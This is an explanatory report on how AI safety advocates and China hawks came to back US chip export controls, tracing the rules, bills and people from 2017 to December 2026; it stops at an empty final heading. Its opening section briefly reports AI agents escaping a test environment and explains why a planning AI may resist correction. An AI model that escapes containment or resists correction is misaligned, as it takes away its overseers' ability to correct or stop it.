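# How AI safety advocates and China hawks came to agree on the AI race and chip controls, and who objected

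## The two groups, the race and the chip controls

AI safety advocates are people and organisations mainly concerned that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. China hawks see China's government as the main threat to the United States and favour confronting or containing it. The two groups developed separately and, for the most part, still worry about different things. By 2026, though, many safety advocates agreed with hawks that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China in AI and that Chinese companies should not have the most advanced computer chips. Other safety advocates think a race with China is one of the likelier ways that catastrophe could happen.

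The two groups agree most on chip controls. The current restrictions on selling chips to China date from October 2022. Washington partly loosened them in 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026. In early December, congressional leaders were close to writing much of the policy into law.

### What each group fears

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. No agreed test exists for either, and official usage has recently made the terms more confusing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest of the chip rules, explains in a footnote that under Executive Order 14434, US agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Its "SI semiconductors" are the chips on which companies train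 and run today's models.

Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers intend. It is hard because engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the system's outputs score well, and a system can score well for reasons its makers never had in mind. A system that can plan has a reason to resist correction whatever its goal, since it cannot reach that goal once people switch it off or retrain it. Loss of control occurs when an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. In July 2026 AI agents escaped their test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Истинският скандал с Nvidia* ("The real Nvidia scandal"), a Bulgarian digest of an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*,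 counts the incident among the growing risks. People could still contain those agents, but safety advocates fear a case in which they could not.

Hawks think about what a rival government would do with AI that works as intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, justifies its newest rule by saying that advanced AI could aid weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These are all things a state would do with AI, rather than things an AI would do against its makers' wishes. Feith (2026), a former US official, told the Senate Banking Committee that America "must win the AI race with China". Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator,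 compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

Both groups use the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the holder could be a machine as easily as a state. Hawks mostly picture the Chinese Communist Party holding this advantage. Safety advocates also picture the AI itself holding it, or whichever small group controls the AI, American or Chinese.

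### Why they can want the same policy, and where they part

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and most of it comes from advanced chips. More compute generally lets a developer train a more capable model and run more copies of it. Few companies can make the chips, and nearly all of those companies depend on the United States or its allies. Speakers at a briefing by FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, concluded that "compute is power", according to the group's readout, *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026).

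Safety advocates can support the same policy without being hostile to China. If the leading developers are far enough ahead, they can slow down and do safety work without being overtaken. Having fewer developers at the frontier also reduces the chances that someone will build a system nobody can stop. Unlike algorithms, chips are physical objects that governments can count, so some safety advocates hope that tracking them could one day help verify an international agreement.

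The two groups support the same policy for different reasons. If China stopped competing, hawks would have little use for the controls, but safety advocates would still want limits on dangerous AI, including AI built by American companies. Hawks would still support the controls if somebody solved alignment, though safety advocates' interest in them would fade.

So the groups tend to divide over measures that bind America as well as China, such as domestic regulation. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of powerful models, would place independent assessors on site at the biggest developers, with access to internal models and staff. Safety advocates generally want rules of this kind, but a hawk may see them as a handicap for America. House members of both parties launched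 the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026 to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Pauses divide the groups more sharply. People who fear losing control of AI see stopping as the obvious response to a system that its makers do not understand. Those who fear Beijing think a pause would hand China the lead unless it stopped too, and they do not trust it to do so. Safety advocates may also see an agreement with Beijing as the only lasting solution, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten both countries. Hawks, out of the same distrust, are more likely to expect Washington to give things away in talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, charged that Donald Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", according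 to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and issues the licences. US law lets the department block or allow exports of advanced chips without input from Congress, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies for a licence, and the bureau reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. The bureau nearly always refuses under a "presumption of denial", but it may agree under "case-by-case" review, often with conditions.

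Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the customer. The bureau grades chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The controls cover chips above a threshold and the servers that contain them. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these items to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, a restricted list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

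The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and the machines that chip factories use. US rules also apply to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, which matters because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the most important machines. Allies have their own rules. The Netherlands has barred ASML since 2019 from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and in 2023 it extended the ban to the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

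Chips still reach Chinese firms despite the controls. Smugglers buy them legally through a third country and then divert them, and FDD Action points to a Justice Department indictment over more than $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. According to *Истинският скандал с Nvidia*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may supply up to a third of China's AI computing power, though nobody can count them directly. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive accepted in closed-door questioning on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

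Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and for years it looked legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. A Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore for time on Nvidia chips that it could not lawfully buy, without any chips entering China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as this trade grew.

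China also makes its own chips. SMIC, its biggest chipmaker, uses imported DUV machines to produce AI processors for Huawei, though the Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the usable share of each wafer at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Developers short of compute can also catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chip controls do not restrict this technique.

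### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 7 October 2022 aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips the bureau called "critical for military advantage". The bureau tightened the rule on 17 October 2023, among other things barring unlicensed exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended their reach over foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

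In its last days the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The replacement it promised "in the future" took eighteen months.

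Meanwhile, in 2025 Trump approved sales to China of two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, over the objections of some members of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, supporters of looser rules hoped to keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers, while opponents said the sales would fill gaps that China could not yet fill itself. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that the administration extended the permission to Nvidia's much stronger H200 in December 2025. A January 2026 rule put H200 licences under case-by-case review, with conditions such as third-party testing in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the rule kept the presumption of denial for the same chips when they came from other countries.

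By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to the licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling the H200 to China.

The bureau began tightening the controls again on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that exporters also need licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, went further. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS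 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, which implies about 16,000 TPP per chip. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies, and to the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved parties. The rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule.

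The remote access rule's legal footing is shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill granting it power over remote access, apparently because the bureau thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. The administration was also divided. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule.

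### The bills in December 2026

Hawks in Congress want chip controls set by statute, because each administration can reverse the licences and rules of the one before it. For more than a year their bills stalled. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Then in November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to a Singapore customer suspected of passing restricted chips to China, and leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to that year's defence bill.

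Three measures appear to have made it into the defence bill. Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report of the same endorsement. Negotiators had not yet released the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it, before any of the three becomes law.

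As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip sales, which Congress could then block by joint resolution. According to Eastland, the version intended for the defence bill would stop sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described a permanent ban, and the published text will show which account is correct.

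The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. The MATCH Act passed the same committee 36 to 8 in April, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. It would have Washington press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools for China, and impose American controls on those countries' companies if the allies refuse. Negotiators softened one provision so that ASML and others could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

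The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill has not moved in the Senate since. The Overwatch Act now covers part of that bill's purpose, with language against Chinese firms using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

Industry groups representing Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied hard against the bills. Roll Call, citing Axios, names Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, as a notable exception among the big AI companies. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that on the morning of 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He made that rough estimate before word of Scott's consent got out, so the odds have presumably improved.

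Even if all three pass, the bills would govern only what China can obtain, not how American developers use the resulting lead. Safety advocates hold three positions on that question. Some want the United States and its allies to reach the most powerful AI before China does and use the margin to make it safe. Others want to control chips without racing, so that China's slower progress gives the United States time to be cautious. A third group opposes racing at all, arguing that competition for the lead pushes both countries to build systems that neither can control, and wants Washington to seek limits that bind both sides.

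## How the agreement formed, from 2017 to 2026

Opposition to racing is the oldest of the three positions, and people worried about advanced AI were publicly endorsing it in 2017. The other two developed over the following years, mostly in Washington and partly among people who had started with the same worries about AI.

### The norm against racing, 2017 to 2018

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference held in California that year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the 23 principles. Under the fifth, "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under the last, superintelligence should serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization".

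Read strictly, the last principle rules out much of what some safety advocates later supported, since a coalition of democracies is not all humanity. A defender of the democratic lead could reply that the coalition would share the benefits. The fifth principle is narrower than its heading suggests, because it concerns teams, and the institute seems to have had companies in mind. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It* (Conn, 2017), an article the institute published about the principle, described developers competing for money, prestige and market power. The one principle that mentions an arms race covers only lethal autonomous weapons. None of this guidance covered what a careful team should do if its rival answered to a hostile government.

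OpenAI made a more definite promise in its 2018 charter. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

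The charter also contains most of the argument for leading. OpenAI held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affected society. The promise to assist applied only to projects that OpenAI judged safe and well intentioned, so it would not have obliged the company to give way to a Chinese laboratory that it distrusted. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's newer statement of what guides it, leaves the promise out. In it, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

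Meanwhile the race had also become one between countries. In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history written in 2026, traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. Companies soon began to use those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman had privately told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later decided this was "a sales pitch". If the report is right, Altman was urging officials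 to fund a race a year before OpenAI published its promise to stop competing.

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were already warning against talk of an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They accepted that it had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals. But they thought the talk was itself a hazard, in addition to any actual race, because developers who think they are racing have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict may rise too. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at its conference, so the warning was not a fringe view among people who studied AI and society. Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued to make it. He co-wrote the research behind Transformer's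 history, where he calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

### CSET and the people around it, 2019 to 2021

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that feared an AI catastrophe, recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning.

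The public description of the new centre was much less specific. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced it as a home for policy analysis of security and emerging technologies, and Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* promised nonpartisan technical advice. These aims were consistent with worry about AI catastrophe, since someone with that worry could well want officials to understand the technology. But people who read only CSET's work might not have learned why its main funder cared about the subject.

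Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million for CSET, and another $38.9 million over three years in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With the earlier grant, the total comes to about $102 million. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser to entrepreneurs, also named CSET as one of four organisations to support in its report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. So at least some effective altruists thought of the centre as a way to reduce catastrophic risk.

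Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had ties to both camps. He had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded, and had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He then served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, joined the Biden White House in 2021, and in July 2022 became president of RAND, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Few people could have explained Bostrom's concerns to intelligence officials in terms they would take seriously, and Matheny's career probably did more than any publication to make those conversations possible.

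CSET's researchers soon took up export controls. Carrick Flynn, who had also worked at the Oxford institute, wrote a CSET brief in 2020 on which parts of AI the United States could usefully control. He was sceptical about controlling general-purpose software, algorithms and data, which spread easily, and thought chipmaking equipment was a better target. This was an early form of the chokepoint argument, which holds that a government seeking to slow a rival's AI should control the input that few suppliers make and that can't be sent electronically.

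Saif Khan, another CSET researcher, testified to the Senate on the same subject in 2021. He asked for controls, and he also asked the United States to avoid races to the bottom, in which rivals drop safeguards to keep up with one another. The two requests fit together for anyone who thinks a lead gives a country room to be cautious, but they are harder to reconcile for someone who thinks controls will themselves convince Beijing it is in a race. Khan's testimony helps date the change, since he supported controls and still voiced the concern behind the Asilomar principle four years after that principle was written. Advocates in 2026 often argue for the same controls without raising that concern.

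In 2021 the commission on which Matheny served recommended much the same controls as a researcher at an institution that safety money had built, but from a different starting point. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Transformer describes its members as mostly industry insiders. Its report warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Defense Department and AI companies. Some of those companies would profit from the last two requests, and none of the three depends on a fear of losing control of AI.

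### Who was behind the October 2022 rule

People have argued since the chip rule of 7 October 2022 about how much safety advocates influenced it. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, traces the key work to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. It names Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Chhabra and Buchanan became White House technology advisers.

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made the strongest claim, that the rule "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence was that CSET members and alumni held the White House posts best placed to shape the controls and had earlier written and spoken at length about using export rules to slow China's AI.

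That evidence shows that these officials held the relevant opinion and had the opportunity to act on it, but not that CSET or Open Philanthropy directed them. People routinely go from think tanks into government and try to do what they recommended, without their old employer steering them. No document appears to have come to light showing that CSET drafted the rule or that Open Philanthropy asked for it. Matheny had left for RAND three months before the rule came out, although rules of this size take long enough to prepare that he could still have had a hand in it. Someone whose salary came from Open Philanthropy's grant also did not necessarily share the foundation's fears.

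Hawks had their own reasons to want the rule, and their influence had been growing for years. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the first Trump administration's 2017 security strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Tariffs followed, then a ban on federal purchases of equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Under Joe Biden, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and the export controls came two months later. The government might have restricted chips even without help from effective altruists. The official justification for the rule also concerned military advantage, not loss of control of AI.

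Effective altruist readers were divided over the charge when Jacobin first made it in 2023. Some accepted that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls and said that whether this was good depended on how much one feared AI catastrophe. They objected more to Jacobin's other claims. They saw no evidence that the rule had caused havoc in global supply chains, and they doubted that Schmidt was an effective altruist, since he seemed to see AI much as an earlier generation saw the atomic bomb. Others found this last defence too convenient. They argued that if organisations started by effective altruists keep ending up in an arms race, the movement should answer for the result even when the people involved do not share its philosophy.

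CSET's people probably had more influence on the design of the rule, especially its focus on chips and chipmaking tools, than on the decision to confront China, which hawks did much to push for.

### AGI enters China policy, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the rule. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials then grew more concerned about AGI, and three ideas spread among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. All three were familiar from AI safety writing, but officials took the third as a reason to build AGI first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior team came back to China.

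AI safety funders continued to support institutions that advised policymakers. Open Philanthropy funded RAND as well as CSET, and supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. That makes its criticism of the network somewhat more credible, though its author and his co-researchers clearly oppose the race framing.

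Other safety advocates were moving the opposite way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures. At Asilomar, the institute had only asked competitors to cooperate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most widely read case for racing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and thought that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and has more than $1.5 billion in assets, according to Transformer. He now profits if people act on his argument,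 though that does not make it wrong.

The same year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", which set out what he called an "entente strategy". Under it, a coalition of democracies would scale AI fast, block its rivals' access to key chips and offer benefits to those who joined. He credited the idea to a RAND draft, so the best-known plan for a democratic lead came from an institution by then run by Matheny, a former existential-risk researcher.

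In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has long been hawkish on China, went further than either essay. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, with no condition about alignment. One of the commissioners was Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir and the founder of the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology and defence leaders together. He later became an under secretary of state. The recommendation was an awkward success for safety advocates who favoured a US lead, because hawks had accepted that AGI mattered but had taken little interest in why it might be dangerous.

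Opponents of safety rules were using the same argument. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### DeepSeek and the quarrel over Nvidia, 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American systems at much lower cost. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion afterward. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke an order that had "hamstrung" American companies.

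People who already disagreed about chip controls mostly found support for their own view in DeepSeek's success. Critics argued, as Phenomenal World puts it, that either the controls had worked and DeepSeek did not need American chips, or DeepSeek had the chips and the controls had failed. But controls can also slow a company without stopping it, and it is impossible to tell from one good model what DeepSeek could have built with more chips. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, and took this as a reason to enforce the rules better. Amodei kept calling for tighter controls.

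Consensus on the controls still seemed solid that spring. When the administration invited comments on its AI strategy in March, no major technology company dared to propose giving China the best American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited competition with the country as a reason for more data centres, faster government adoption of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

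The break came in the summer, when Trump let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person. Huang argued that America gains if China depends on American chips. Sacks agreed, and said winning the race meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to it, which so offended officials in Beijing that they told companies not to buy the H20.

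Hawks were furious. Security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration wrote to Lutnick that the sales were "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. Safety advocates had a further reason to object. People who expected AGI soon thought the chips could determine who built it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he was right, market share was a sensible measure of victory and selling chips to China did little harm. The administration had rejected both the hawks' view of China and the safety advocates' view of AI, so both groups now had the same opponents, Nvidia and Sacks.

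They lost their first joint fight, over the Gain AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored. Nvidia got Congress to drop the act from the 2025 defence bill. Eastland reports that Banks later told Huang the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

Some safety advocates stayed out of this alliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Such a ban would apply equally to American and Chinese laboratories. More than 106,000 people have signed the statement.

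### One coalition, three bills, 2026

Banks next pursued the AI Overwatch Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff. By mid-July he had got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill, as WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were also included. Beijing reacted immediately, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

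That same week Chhabra, who had gone from CSET to the Biden White House and was now Anthropic's head of national security policy, spoke at the Aspen Security Forum. He estimated the American lead in frontier models at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He also said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped Chinese firms copy its models. Chhabra is the clearest link between CSET in 2019 and the coalition of 2026. His estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with the firms he was accusing.

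In early September the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked the armed services committees to remove all three measures from the defence bill, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic, which supported all three, resigned its membership. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) quotes ITI's reply that its members were "aligned" in believing the bills would undermine the American technology stack, a phrase close to Sacks's.

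Curi also found two conservative groups on Anthropic's side, Heritage Action and American Compass, neither of which is a safety organisation. White House staff had given technical help with the text before it went into the Senate package. Technical help is not an endorsement, but it was a change from the year before, when the White House had backed Nvidia's campaign against Banks.

In the autumn the coalition gained an opportunity from the scandal over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of its advanced chips since June 2024. On 11 November Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, both Democrats, told the White House and the Commerce and State departments to preserve their records on Megaspeed. In their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), they cited reports that officials had known of concerns about the company and had not acted to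 stop the shipments.

Six days later, 15 security and AI policy figures asked the Justice Department to investigate what Nvidia had known about chip smuggling. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI advocacy group that also campaigns for safety rules, organised their letter. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), the signatories included a former inspector general of the CIA, a retired Army general, a Biden official who specialised in chips, and Brad Carson, ARI's president. They wrote that smuggling threatened America's lead and could boost China's "military capabilities and international influence". These are reasons a China hawk would give, although an AI safety group had gathered the signatures.

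The letter's suspicion about Nvidia remains unproven. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that prosecutors regard the company as a witness, not a target, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche had no reason to call it "anything but a good corporate citizen". Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

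Politics helped the coalition as much as the evidence did. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms after a campaign in which data centres and distrust of technology companies were issues. HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood*, a digest of Australian newspaper reporting, reports that China hawks, who had softened while Trump courted Xi Jinping, returned "with a vengeance". Among safety advocates, Steinhauser, the Republican strategist at the Alliance for Secure AI, said he felt "emboldened", and Chris MacKenzie, a Democrat and a vice president of ARI, was similarly confident.

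The two groups still gave different reasons. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, complained that American technology companies were "playing both sides of the US-China AI race". Steinhauser expected AI systems to begin designing their own successors within a year, and he wanted Congress to act before they did. He saw the chip bills as a first step, to be followed by safety legislation for American developers.

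On 3 December, Tim Scott cleared the three measures for the final defence bill. Warren endorsed them the same day, before the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public. Huang now said that the best chips should go to American companies first. Banks, whose 2025 bill would have required that, reminded him that he had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Nvidia had already made a concession on the Chip Security Act. An industry group that included Nvidia had said that tracking exported chips was untested and perhaps technically infeasible, but on 30 November the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its tracking software.

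## The case for a democratic lead

People who want a democratic lead in AI usually accept that the technology could escape its makers' control, but they still want the United States and its allies to build it first. They expect authoritarian governments to keep developing AI if democracies hold back, and they fear that an authoritarian victory would be permanent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done the most to work out this case in public. He first set it out in October 2024, and he and Anthropic revised it several times up to June 2026.

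### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote mainly about what AI could do for health, poverty and economic growth. He expected better medicine to follow almost automatically from better AI, but saw no strong reason to expect the same of peace and democracy. He thought AI would improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats depend on, so people who wanted AI to favour liberty would "have to fight for that outcome".

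Amodei's "current guess" at how to do so was the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and scale AI quickly. The coalition would use the resulting advantage, which might be only temporary, to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which he called the carrot, to more and more countries in return for their support. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same offer.

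Amodei thought the strategy could, at best, lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hoped democracies would use their better AI to get uncensored information to people living under autocratic governments, which might gradually weaken those governments from within.

The strategy took its name from the title of the RAND draft that Amodei credited. In 2026 RAND's president, Jason Matheny, commented on a draft of Amodei's essay on AI policy, as did Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

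Amodei argued that democracies should have the upper hand so that they could avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and prevent human rights abuses inside those states. A China hawk could agree with both reasons. Amodei did not argue in the essay that a lead would leave room for safety work, and he told the coalition to scale quickly. The essay's focus on AI's benefits partly explains the omission, but he still gave no reason for the plan that was specific to AI safety.

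### Aschenbrenner's government project

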